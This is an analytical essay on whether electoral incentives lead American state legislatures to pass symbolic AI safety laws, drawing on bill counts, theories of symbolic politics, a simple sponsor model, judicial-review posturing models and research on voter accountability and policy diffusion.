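# Do elections produce symbolic AI safety laws in the American states?

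## What counts as a state AI safety bill, and who decides its fate?

American states write much of the country's law on artificial intelligence (AI). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, counted 1,208 AI bills introduced across all fifty states in 2025, of which 144 became law (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). A few of the new laws aim to prevent disasters that the most powerful AI models might cause. Many more deal with faked sexual images, chatbots that talk to teenagers about suicide, or health insurers that let software deny claims.

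How much state AI safety laws change conduct is an open question. A symbolic law serves mainly as a public message, because its duties, coverage, penalties or enforcement are too weak to change much conduct. Politicians who need votes have a motive to pass such laws, since voters see the announcement and seldom see what happens afterwards. Whether the state AI laws are symbolic depends partly on who makes them and when those people face voters, and partly on which of the thousand-odd bills concern safety.

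### From bill to law

Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, usually a house and a senate, and a bill must pass both. The steps in the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* are fairly typical. A member files the bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, pass the bill, rewrite it, reject it or take no action. A rules committee then decides whether the whole chamber will vote, and it too may take no action. If the bill reaches the floor, members debate changes to it and then take a final vote. The other chamber repeats these steps. When the two pass different versions, a conference committee with members from each tries to agree on one text, which both chambers must then approve.

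A bill can die from inaction at several of these points, so a legislator can introduce a popular bill, talk about it at home, and never face a vote on it. Most bills end this way or in a similar one. State legislators considered 191,600 bills on all subjects in the 2025–2026 sessions, and fewer than 19,000 (9.7%) had reached a governor by the time of MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, when about a fifth of states were still in session.

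The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or, in Washington and many other states, let it become law by leaving it unsigned past a deadline. Legislatures can override a veto, but 37 states require two-thirds of members to do so and another seven require three-fifths. Governors vetoed only 4.4% of the bills that reached them in 2025–2026, but the rate varied widely by state. Colorado and California had the highest veto rates and New York the fourth highest, and all three had Democratic governors vetoing bills from Democratic legislatures. None of the three legislatures overrode a veto in that period. These states have also passed the most ambitious AI laws, so a veto is close to final for the bills that matter most here.

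For example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, in 2024 and signed a narrower successor from the same senator a year later. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, the stricter of two bills on companion chatbots, and signed the other, SB 243. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described this choice as largely siding with the technology groups that had lobbied on both bills. Before SB 243 reached him, his office took part in the deliberations, legislators weakened the bill, and two prominent child safety groups withdrew their support, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*.

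### Short sessions

Legislators do all this in little time. According to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, 46 legislatures meet every year, four (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) meet only in odd-numbered years, and only nine have full-time members. Eleven states set no limit on the length of a session, but Utah allows only 45 calendar days, and Oregon allows 160 in odd years and 35 in even ones.

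Short legislative sessions are deliberate. Colorado cut its session to 120 days in 1988, and Nevada's voters imposed the same limit by constitutional amendment in 1998, according to *Inside the Legislative Process*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, a yearly review from New York University (NYU) (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), notes that the shorter even-year sessions exist partly to give members time to campaign.

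Legislatures with short sessions usually have part-time members and small staffs. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures*, which uses surveys from 2014 and 2015, reports that legislatures in the most professional group averaged 1,250 staff each and paid members about $82,000 a year, while those in the least professional group averaged 160 staff and paid about $18,000. A legislature in the least professional group seems more likely to borrow a text from elsewhere or pass something simple than to draft rules for advanced AI from scratch.

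Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce them. This is one reason to be careful with counts of "new" bills in any single year.

### Who enforces the laws, and when everyone faces voters

Once an AI law is enacted, its effect usually depends on the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who decides whether to bring cases under it. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the supreme court appoints one in Tennessee.

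Legislatures grant attorneys general authority over particular areas and can widen or narrow it later, as MultiState's *AG 101* explains. The Texas AI law of 2025, for example, lets the attorney general demand a wide range of documents about a company's AI systems, including material the law does not otherwise require the company to keep. Many of the laws on faked images create crimes, so police and prosecutors enforce them, and some let victims sue.

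Most legislators face voters in November of even-numbered years. On 3 November 2026, 88 of the 99 state legislative chambers, in 46 states, held elections, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative elections, 2026*. The other four states hold theirs in odd-numbered years. Virginia and New Jersey both elected their lower houses in 2025, while Louisiana and Mississippi vote every four years. All four vote in 2027, for 578 of the country's 7,386 seats, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative elections, 2027*.

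Virginia's legislators dealt with their 2025 AI bills a few months before an election, while most of their counterparts elsewhere had more than a year to go. The Texas legislature never holds a regular session in an election year. If approaching elections bring out AI bills, the effect should show up in comparisons between states with different calendars.

### Five kinds of AI bill

"AI bill" is a loose label. Five kinds of bill account for most of the debate about safety, and at least one of each kind has become law.

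The first group is frontier safety laws, which impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. The laws usually define these frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The best-known of these laws is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

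Chatbot and child-safety laws cover products already in millions of homes. California's SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend or confidant) to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, every three hours, to take a break.

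Deepfake laws, by far the most popular kind, target realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Most punish the person who makes or spreads the fake. Texas's SB 441 also requires websites and apps that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

Laws on automated decisions restrict the use of software to decide things like a loan, a job application or a medical claim. Nebraska's LB 77, a narrow example, prohibits a health insurer's reviewer from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity based on an algorithm alone. In 2024 Colorado imposed a much broader duty on developers and users of "high-risk" systems to guard against discrimination, and later scaled it back. Legislators in other states introduced about a dozen similar bills in 2025, and none became law.

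Study commissions are the mildest of the five. Mississippi's SB 2426 set up a task force to study AI and imposed no rules. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 34 states studying AI in mid-2025, 24 of them through a special group and ten through a standing committee. They call bills of this type "primarily symbolic or exploratory". A commission can be symbolic, a way to look busy, or exploratory, a way for a part-time legislature to learn enough to write a decent law, and only what comes after it shows which.

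Some laws fall outside all five. Twenty-two of the 144 laws from 2025 applied only to government agencies, such as a California rule requiring police to disclose when they used AI to write a report. Others allow the testing of driverless cars or, in Montana, protect a "right to compute".

### Two meanings of "safety"

In its narrow sense, "AI safety" means preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models, such as mass-casualty attacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. In its broad sense, it covers any harm from AI, including discrimination, fraud, invasion of privacy and bad advice from chatbots to children.

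The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*, though they are writing about research rather than legislation. They grant that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. They think this is a mistake because it sorts harms arbitrarily, and because people who count as experts on "safety" get invited into the political conversation while specialists on bias or privacy do not.

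Usage in the states is also inconsistent. MultiState reserves "AI safety laws" for the frontier statutes of California and New York, but the Los Angeles Times used the phrase in a headline about the veto of a chatbot bill, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). In *The State of State AI*, a study for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) put "AI safety" and "frontier/foundation" bills in separate categories, which made up 5.4% and 2.9% of the bills they tracked.

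Harding and Kirk-Giannini may well be right about how to define the field, but a single verdict on all these laws would be misleading, so the sections below cover both senses and judge them separately. The harms that chatbot and deepfake laws address have already happened to identifiable people, some of whose families have sued, and a state can check whether a warning appears on a screen. The catastrophes that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent have mostly not happened. Few voters could tell a strong frontier law from a weak one, and a decade without a catastrophe could follow either. Legislators therefore face different temptations in the two cases, and outsiders have much weaker evidence for judging frontier laws.

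### How many bills there are

MultiState recorded fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. It reports that 99 of the 2024 bills and 144 of the 2025 bills became law, though the counts on its own pages sometimes differ by one. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives a figure of 49 laws passed in 2023, but that series does not match MultiState's, since it has 131 laws for 2024 instead of 99.

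Introductions of state AI bills roughly doubled in 2025 while new laws rose by less than half, so the share of bills that passed fell from about 16% to about 12%. That is still a little above the average for state bills, even though it understates the true rate. New York often uses two companion bills to make one law, and MultiState counts both as introductions.

Other trackers give very different totals for 2025, mainly because they count different things. MultiState counts anything that touches on AI, including task forces, budget items, facial recognition and driverless cars. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) reports that Brennen and colleagues at NYU found 159 AI laws, and that their center separately counted another 37 on data centers. The gap between 144 and 159 is probably due to judgment calls about borderline laws.

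Gluck and colleagues' counts are the outliers, at 210 bills and 20 "enacted". They were looking for measures that could affect private companies that build or use AI, so they left out criminal statutes (including most deepfake laws), workforce training, task forces, and bills that mention AI only in passing. Their enacted total also excludes laws that apply only to government.

| Tracker | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | What the laws column includes |
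|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Anything related to AI, broadly defined |
| Brennen and colleagues | no total given | 159 | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | Bills with direct effects on private companies, some still unsigned |

Even the count of 20 enacted bills is too high, because Gluck and colleagues, who published in October 2025, called a bill "enacted" once both chambers had passed it. Governors had signed only eleven by then, and the other nine were awaiting a decision. Newsom later vetoed at least two of the nine, AB 1064 and SB 7, so at most 18 became law. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports the veto of SB 7, a bill on automated firing and discipline at work.

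The disagreement shrinks a great deal when everyone counts the same kind of law. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 concern deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates, 22 bind only public agencies, and 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI. That last figure is not far from 18, and the firm describes most of the 28 as narrow, often limited to one profession or use.

The other 116 laws can still have real effects, since a deepfake law can put someone in prison. But citing "more than a thousand AI bills" as evidence that the states are regulating AI companies overstates the number of laws that do so by a factor of about forty. Only two of the 144 laws, one in California and one in New York, addressed safety in the narrow sense of preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models.

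## What makes a law symbolic, and why would elections reward one?

Counting AI laws does not show whether any of them changes what companies do. Long before anyone regulated AI, political scientists were asking why a legislature would pass a law that does very little. Murray Edelman explained in the early 1960s what the public gets from such a law, and about a decade later David Mayhew explained what politicians get from voting for it.

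### Reassurance for the public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), Edelman asked why the intended beneficiaries of American business regulation seldom complained, even though the statutes often failed to deliver what legislators had promised. A common explanation was apathy. Edelman pointed out that apathy is a state of mind, whereas researchers can observe "quiescence", the absence of protest. People might be quiescent because they do not care, because they see no prospect of winning, or because they already have what they wanted from the government. Edelman set out to explain how the last of these could happen when the statute had delivered so little.

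His answer was that groups want two things from government. They want resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, and symbols, meaning signs that somebody has suppressed a threat to them. A law can supply a symbol on the day it passes, before anyone has enforced it.

Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) carried the argument further by matching these interests to kinds of group. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the main passages in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Small, organized groups have precise information and pursue specific gains. The large, unorganized public has hazy information, responds to signs that a threat is under control, and rarely gets anything tangible. One statute can satisfy both, because it can reassure the public without taking the industry's money. Edelman thought that antitrust law, utility regulation and banking controls were useful to most voters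 largely as reassurance. He also thought this reassurance did damage, since an industry can take more from a reassured public than from one with no law at all. His example was the Federal Communications Commission, which he thought emphasized public service most when it let broadcasters concentrate their control of an area. Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) made a similar point about utility laws, which did little to lower rates but still reassured customers.

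Edelman's most useful claim for judging AI laws is that the provisions of a statute that matter least for who gets what receive the most publicity, while the most significant provisions receive the least. Anyone can check this for a given law by comparing the governor's press release with the clauses that cost companies money.

Edelman's theory has weaknesses. Kling places the book in the intellectual climate of the 1950s, with its Freudian pessimism and studies of the "authoritarian personality", and Edelman wrote that many people think in stereotypes and cannot tolerate complexity. The theory also makes it tempting to call any law symbolic. Kling used it to dismiss the new federal consumer finance agency and its champion, Elizabeth Warren, as mere reassurance. One of his readers objected that banks would have no reason to fight Warren if the agency were so meaningless, and another suggested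 that the banks might only be pretending to fight her.

I think the first reader has the better argument, though an industry may also fight a weak law because it expects a stronger one to follow. Opposition from companies is evidence that a law has some content, but it does not show how much.

### What legislators get out of it

In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew reached a similar conclusion without any theory of mass psychology. He asked what members of Congress would do if they cared about re-election, and found three kinds of activity.

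Advertising means spreading one's name in a favorable light, with little or no content about issues. Newsletters are the classic example. Of 158 House members questioned in the mid-1960s, 121 sent them regularly. Credit claiming means persuading people that one is personally responsible for something good the government did. Position-taking means making a public statement, such as a vote, that pleases the people whose support one needs.

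Credit claiming works best for small, local benefits such as a dam. Voters will doubt a member who boasts of having passed a bill to curb inflation, partly because 535 members could make the same claim and partly because voters have no easy way to check it. So on large matters politicians take positions instead. As Mayhew puts it, "the position itself is the political commodity". He quotes a congressman who was proud of having sponsored an act but found that his audiences took in only that it might help people, so he stopped mentioning his sponsorship and talked about his support.

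A legislator who votes for a child-safety law is rewarded for taking that position, whatever the law achieves, and gains little more by finding out two years later whether anyone enforced it. Wikisum's *Mayhew*, an unsigned set of study notes, lists symbolism among the consequences Mayhew drew for Congress as a whole, along with delay and a preference for benefits that go to particular recipients.

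A claim of personal credit is easier to believe in a state legislature than in Congress, because an average state chamber has about 75 members and a bill on an unusual subject often has one visible sponsor. Mayhew allowed for something similar in Congress, where members who specialize can claim credit with a small audience that follows the details, such as an interest group or a newspaper. In the 1960s, the postal unions watched the post office committees closely and gave money and volunteers to members who did what they wanted on pay. The sponsor of a state AI bill can claim credit with the few groups that read it and take a position in front of everyone else.

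*Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper on Congress, complicates the cynical reading. It finds that members who claim credit more often are more effective lawmakers. Survey respondents believed such claims and responded well to them, but few of the claims reach the public, even though communication now costs almost nothing. Claiming credit and legislative work seem to go together, at least in Congress, so a sponsor's press conference is poor evidence that a law is empty.

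Electoral motives can also produce substantial laws. Mayhew noticed that members of Congress in danger of losing sometimes gamble on a new issue. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, for example, won narrowly in 1962 and then set out to build a reputation in consumer affairs. The Magnuson–Moss Act of 1975, the federal law on product warranties, is still in force. The motive behind an AI bill therefore does not determine what the bill will do.

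### Telling a symbolic law from its neighbors

A law should therefore count as symbolic if it is too weak to change much conduct, whatever its sponsor's motive. A sincere sponsor can write such a law by accident, and a rival's threat to write a better law can lead a cynical sponsor to write a good one.

On the day it is signed, a weak compromise looks much like a symbolic law. Its supporters gave up some of what they wanted to get the votes or the governor's signature. If what remains still changes conduct, the law is modest rather than symbolic. For example, a bill might begin by requiring outside inspections and end up requiring only incident reports. If companies then report incidents they would have kept quiet, the law has an effect. The record of amendments shows what the bargaining removed, but whether the remaining provisions work can be judged only by what companies do after enactment.

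A first step is a limited law that legislators mean to build on. Almost every sponsor of a thin law calls it a first step, so the label alone is weak evidence of that intent. The label is more credible when the law includes a means of extending it, such as a duty to report data, an agency with power to write further rules, or a date on which the legislature must revisit the subject. Even then, the label is a prediction that can turn out false if the legislature never returns to the subject.

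A message bill is never meant to pass. It isn't a symbolic law because it never becomes law, but it lets a legislator take a position with even less effort than a symbolic law requires. Low passage rates aren't enough to identify message bills, since most state bills die and many of their sponsors wanted them to pass. Better signs are a sponsor who never asks for a hearing, or who files the same text year after year without looking for votes.

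### A test by features

Sponsors do not announce that a law is for show, so a test has to rely on the text of the law and the arrangements around it. Five features matter most. The last column of the table applies them to a typical study commission.

| Feature | Question | Sign of a symbolic law | Typical study commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whom does the law bind? | Hardly anyone whose conduct causes the harm | Its own members |
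| Duty | What must they do that they would not do anyway? | Vague duties, or duties that match existing practice | Meet, and perhaps write a report |
| Checking | Who finds out whether they did it? | Nobody outside the company | Anyone who looks for the report |
| Penalty | What does a breach cost? | Less than compliance would | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Who brings the case, and with what staff and money? | An office with no extra staff or budget | No one |

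Scoring a law by adding up its features would mislead, because the features depend on one another. Suppose the fine for a breach is $1 million, and the state discovers one breach in ten and brings a case for one in five of those. The expected fine is $1 million × 0.1 × 0.2, or $20,000. A company that cared only about the fine would ignore a duty that costs $100,000 to meet, and would still ignore it if the fine were $2 million. Real companies also worry about their reputation, private lawsuits and customers who ask for proof of compliance, so a low expected fine does not prove that a law has no effect. But it is a reason to check for these other pressures before assuming that companies obey.

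A law with narrow coverage is not necessarily symbolic. Nebraska's law on health insurers' use of algorithms binds one industry in one type of decision, but it covers the people whose conduct legislators had in mind. A frontier safety law that binds only a handful of developers may also have the right coverage. A threshold or exemption is a warning sign when it leaves out the companies the law's announcement was about.

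A test like this must be able to show that a law is not symbolic. Legislators take positions all the time, and if every popular law they announce counts as symbolic, no evidence could count against the theory. It would be evidence that a law is not symbolic if a company changed a practice it would otherwise have kept, a regulator received information it would not otherwise have had, or a court ordered a remedy.

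### Study commissions

Commissions do badly on every row of the table except checking, since anyone can see whether a report exists. They are also common. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found AI committees in 31 states, close to the 34 states that Dawson and colleagues counted as studying AI in mid-2025. Only 18 of the 31 had published a report.

They searched for committees with 64 queries that combined terms for a branch of government, for AI and for a committee. For each state, they read the top ten results of each query until they found a relevant committee. A committee counted if it had a website, or if an enacted bill or executive order had created it. The 31 committees may therefore include some that did little after they were created, and the 13 without a published report may include some that were still working. The missing reports suggest that some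 states may have set up committees for appearances, but they don't establish that all 13 did.

The contents of the 18 reports are more telling. Migineishvili and colleagues coded the benefits and risks in each report and compared the risks with a published catalogue of AI risks drawn from research. Across sectors of the economy, the reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks. Their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague, and covered only some of the risks that worry researchers. But the team compared officials with specialists in human–computer interaction, who have their own priorities, and legislators who want growth in their state may have good reasons to dwell on benefits.

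However, Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. If the committees caused those laws, they were a first step in the full sense, and the table is wrong about them because it covers only the first day. But a legislature with many members interested in AI is likely both to create a committee and to pass laws, so the committee may have no effect. Comparing the same state before and after its committee reported would help to separate these explanations, as would checking whether the later laws followed the committee's recommendations. Until someone does that, the association is a good reason not to dismiss commissions in general, but it is only weak evidence that any particular one led to laws.

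### When everyone complies and the harm remains

AMBER Alerts, the American system for broadcasting news of an abducted child, provide an opposite test case for the table. The idea began in Texas after a kidnapper murdered a girl named Amber Hagerman in Arlington in 1996. The public was dismayed by the crime and by the police's inability to appeal quickly for help.

In 2008 Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller called AMBER alerts "crime control theater", their term for an appealing policy that answers public panic about a crime but does little about the crime itself. They gave three reasons for doubt. An alert saves a life only if several unlikely things happen almost at once: the police learn enough, the message goes out, and a stranger spots the right car in time. Officials must decide whether to issue one while they still know very little. And the alerts can help only if a faster response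 can save the child, which Griffin and Miller thought was probably not true in the most dangerous cases.

A later study, *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, found that the cases officials counted as successes resembled, on the factors researchers could measure, cases in which the child came home safely and the alert played no part. That suggests there was little real risk in either group. *Social Psychological Influences on the Popularity of Amber Alerts* (Sicafuse and Miller 2010) nonetheless describes widespread public support for a system that may not work. According to *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, the system also leads parents to assume the government is taking care of child abduction, and it draws public attention away from abductions by relatives, which make up the vast majority. This is very close to Edelman's quiescence.

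The evidence is not conclusive. Strangers rarely kidnap and murder children, so a system that prevented a few of these murders would be hard to tell from one that prevented none. Many people would think a few rescued children well worth some useless alerts. Miller worked on several of these studies, so they are not fully independent of one another.

AMBER Alerts also show a gap in the feature test. Police and broadcasters do act, so the policy changes conduct and is not symbolic as defined above. If Griffin and Miller are right, it still fails because that conduct does not reduce the harm. A safety law should therefore also be judged by whether perfect compliance would make the harm less likely. Frontier safety laws may be more prone to this problem than most, since a developer could publish every document a state demands, and follow each of them, without making a catastrophe less likely.

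### A small model of the sponsor's choice

An example with made-up numbers shows when a legislator gains more from sponsoring a weak AI safety bill than a strong one. The sponsor loses 6 points to industry opposition with the strong bill and 2 with the weak one. Either bill brings the sponsor news coverage worth *H* points, because most stories report only that the state has acted on AI. With probability *q*, voters notice what the bill contains, and then they reward the sponsor of the strong bill with another 8 points.

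The strong bill is worth *H* + 8*q* − 6 to the sponsor, and the weak one is worth *H* − 2. The headline's value, *H*, is the same for both, so the strong bill is worth more only if 8*q* is greater than 4, which means *q* must exceed 0.5.

| Chance that voters notice the content | Strong bill | Weak bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *H* − 5.2 | *H* − 2 |
| 0.5 | *H* − 2 | *H* − 2 |
| 0.9 | *H* + 1.2 | *H* − 2 |

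These numbers illustrate Edelman's distinction between organized and unorganized groups. The sponsor loses the full 6 because the industry always reads the bill, but gains only a fraction of the 8 because the public may not read it.

The threshold is the difference in cost divided by the extra reward, here 4 ÷ 8. If organized campaigners doubled the reward for a strong bill to 16, the threshold would fall to 0.25. An amendment that cut industry opposition to the strong bill from 6 to 4 would have the same effect. If the sponsor personally valued the policy at 3, the strong bill would be the better choice at any *q* above 0.125. Many legislators do care about policy, which is one reason to expect some strong laws even when voters are not paying attention.

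Whether the sponsor acts at all depends on the size of the headline, *H*. Suppose *H* is 5 and *q* is 0.1. The weak bill is then worth 3, the strong one −0.2, and doing nothing 0, so if critics shamed the sponsor out of the weak bill, they would get no bill. If *H* is below 2, even the weak bill is worth less than doing nothing. *H* could be small for an ordinary legislator, since *Credit Claiming and Accountability* finds that few claims of credit reach the public.

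Nobody has measured *q* for an AI bill, but legislators seem to think voters see little. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, the political scientist Steven Rogers mentioned a survey in which only 15% of state legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies they disliked.

### Courts and bold laws

A politician can also get a headline from a law that is too bold, if a court will block it before it does much damage. Fox and Stephenson (2011) model this in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, where "posturing" means drastic action that a politician lacks the information to justify. Posturing is almost the reverse of passing a weak law, but in both cases the politician wants to look good before an election.

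The model has one leader and one voter. The leader chooses between a normal policy and an extraordinary one, such as price controls or a sweeping surveillance program. The normal policy is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half. A competent leader knows which policy is right, while an incompetent one knows only the odds and so should always choose the normal policy. The voter sees the choice but not its outcome, then estimates the probability that the leader is competent.

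If incompetent leaders always chose the normal policy, only competent leaders would act boldly, so bold action would prove competence. For example, if the normal policy is correct with probability *p* = 0.8 and half of all leaders are competent, a leader who picks the normal policy is competent with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%, while one who acts boldly looks 100% competent. An incompetent leader can get that higher reputation by acting boldly, but this cuts the chance of a correct policy from 0.8 to 0.2. If the chance of re-election equals the leader's reputation, Fox and Stephenson's formula implies that an incompetent leader will sometimes make this trade whenever the weight they put on good policy, as against holding office, is below about 48%. Incompetent leaders act boldly at most 1 − *p* of the time, or 20% in this example, because bold action stops impressing the voter once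 too many of them take it.

Fox and Stephenson then add a judge who wants what the voter wants, has an imperfect idea of which policy is right, and can strike down the extraordinary policy. Because the judge may stop a bad policy from taking effect, the leader risks less by proposing it. This "bailout effect" encourages posturing. But a leader whose policy the judge strikes down also looks less competent to the voter, and this "legitimation effect" can discourage posturing. Either effect can be larger. When the judge always strikes down the extraordinary policy, only the bailout effect remains, and incompetent leaders posture the most.

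In one of the paper's examples, a better-informed judge makes the voter worse off. Half of leaders are competent, *p* is 0.8, and leaders put a weight of 0.2 on policy. When the judge's information is barely better than a coin toss, the judge always defers, incompetent leaders posture about 12% of the time, and the final policy is right 86.42% of the time. When the information is right 70.1% of the time, the judge starts to act on it, posturing rises to about 15%, and the final policy is right 86.26% of the time. The loss is small and depends on the numbers chosen. In another example, where only a fifth of leaders are competent, the judge strikes down every bold policy. Posturing rises from about 14.5% to 20%, but the share of right policies still rises from 77% to 80%. Courts can encourage bad bills and still leave the public better off, because they also strike down bad bills.

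If the ruling comes after the election, the voter learns nothing from it in time, so the bailout remains but the penalty to the leader's reputation disappears. Posturing is then worse than with no court at all. A lawsuit over a state AI law can easily outlast the sponsor's next campaign. Ward and Gabel's *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing* extends the model to separate review before a law takes effect from review afterwards. The worry is greatest when review comes before, because legislators can then count on a court to overturn an irresponsible law before anyone feels the consequences.

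Fox and Stephenson suggest that the same reasoning might apply when a national body reviews local decisions. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would fit that description. State legislators who expect Washington to preempt their AI law have less reason to worry about its quality, and they can blame Washington afterwards. A governor's veto may protect legislators in a similar way, though governors also face voters, unlike the judge in the model.

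This shows what could happen but is not evidence that it has. The model contains no lobbyists, and it gives the leader the same policy goals as the voter. Its single decision-maker also fits a governor better than one legislator among 75. Fox and Stephenson take no position on any real policy, and they stress that bold action is sometimes right and that outsiders find it hard to tell when. If a court struck down an AI law, that would not show that the legislators who wrote it were posturing.

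### Do voters reward anything state legislators do?

The most serious objection to the electoral explanation is that voters may barely reward or punish state legislators for the laws they pass. In *Electoral Accountability for State Legislative Roll Calls and Ideological Representation* (2017), Rogers tested whether legislators lost votes when they cast unpopular roll-call votes or when their ideology fitted their districts badly. Neither analysis produced compelling evidence that elections hold most state legislators accountable. His later book goes further, arguing that legislators' fates depend more on the performance of the White House than on that of the statehouse, according to Route Fifty's *Are elections enough to keep state legislators in check?* (2023).

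Rogers told Grossmann that about 11% of voters can recall the name of their state representative. Asked whether they could name anything their legislator had done, 75% said no or did not know. Rogers also said that in single-member districts from 2001 to 2020, about 35% of incumbents faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election, about 2% typically lost a primary, and between 6% and 10% lost a general election. Rogers put the correlation between changes in the Democratic Party's share of state house seats and changes in its share of US House seats at 0.96.

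If voters know this little, *q* in the small model is close to zero and a strong bill earns almost nothing extra. But *H* is close to zero as well. Voters who cannot name their legislator are no more likely to reward a symbolic law than a serious one, so elections would give legislators little reason to pass symbolic laws.

Christopher Warshaw, whom Grossmann interviewed alongside Rogers, accepts that accountability is low but thinks fear of losing still influences legislators. He estimates that an extreme state legislator loses one or two percentage points in a general election, compared with perhaps three or four for a member of Congress. He and Devin Caughey found that state policy slowly follows public opinion. Virginia expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, under Republican legislators who had just seen Democrats gain seats. Rogers replies that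 legislators may stop being cautious if they learn that voters rarely hold them accountable, just as drivers may stop slowing down once they learn there is no speed trap.

Evidence on how well votes match opinion is similarly mixed. Matsusaka (2024) studied laws that opponents had challenged by referendum, and found that legislators had voted with the majority of the public 66% of the time. The rate is probably higher for laws in general, since a referendum challenge is a sign that something went wrong. Other research finds that specific policies match majority opinion only about half the time. This evidence helps little in telling symbolic laws from real ones, because if most voters want the state to do something about AI, a toothless law counts as matching public opinion just as a tough one does.

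Primaries give legislators another reason to pass symbolic laws. Rogers finds that legislators with more extreme voting records, and those more loyal to their party, do better in primaries. About 83% of incumbents face no primary opponent, but that may be partly because they have kept their party's most active voters happy. Those voters hear legislators' positions more than they read bills, so a law with an appealing title and weak duties could be enough to satisfy them.

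Donors and organized groups are different, and the reply that relies on them partly undercuts the case for symbolic laws. Mayhew's postal unions tracked what the committees did and rewarded members for it. For such a group *q* is close to 1, and an empty bill will not fool it. A legislator who depends on technology companies has a motive to write a weak law, while one who depends on child-safety campaigners has a motive to write a strong one. The weak law benefits the companies, so it comes closer to Edelman's picture, in which the organized side gets the substance and everyone else gets a symbolic gesture.

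Ambition for higher office is the motive that best fits the idea of a symbolic law. Warshaw finds much more accountability for governors than for legislators. A legislator who wants to be governor, or to go to Congress, needs to become known to a much larger electorate that has never heard of them and will not read the statute. A headline helps that legislator far more than it helps a colleague with a safe seat and no plans to leave, and *q* is no higher. The sponsors of the California and New York frontier safety laws both ran for Congress in 2026, so they could have had this motive, though a serious law would have helped their campaigns too. If elections produce symbolic AI laws, they should do so most often where the sponsor is seeking higher office and no organized group is checking the text.

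## What do studies of earlier state laws say about copying under electoral pressure?

A legislator who wants a headline soon can often copy a law that another state has already passed. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy among governments when one government's choice affects another's. Political scientists have studied it for more than half a century, on subjects from lotteries to smoking bans, and some have examined whether an approaching election changes how legislators copy.

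The research began in 1969, when Jack Walker asked which states innovate most. He counted any program as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, so even the fortieth state to pass a law was innovating. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), Walker built an index from the states' adoptions of 88 policies, and critics then doubted that one index could compare policies and periods fairly. Most researchers began studying one policy at a time instead.

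If two neighboring states pass the same law a year apart, the second may have copied the first, or both may have had similar voters and the same budget trouble. Legislators do have the means to copy. *How Often Do States Study Each Other?* found that the research briefs staff prepare for legislators frequently reported on other states' policies. A state's innovativeness and proximity affected how much attention its policies got. It is harder to establish whether the briefs change any votes.

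### Four reasons to follow another government

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separate four ways in which one government's law can lead to another's.

- Learning: officials see that a smoking ban elsewhere did not empty the restaurants, so they pass one.
- Economic competition: a town leaves smoking legal because its diners could drive to the next town.
- Imitation: a small city passes a ban because the big city nearby has one and the small city's leaders want to look like it.
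- Coercion: the federal government threatens to withhold highway money, and states raise their drinking age.

Of the ways policies spread between states, learning and imitation are the easiest to confuse. Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping your hand off a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

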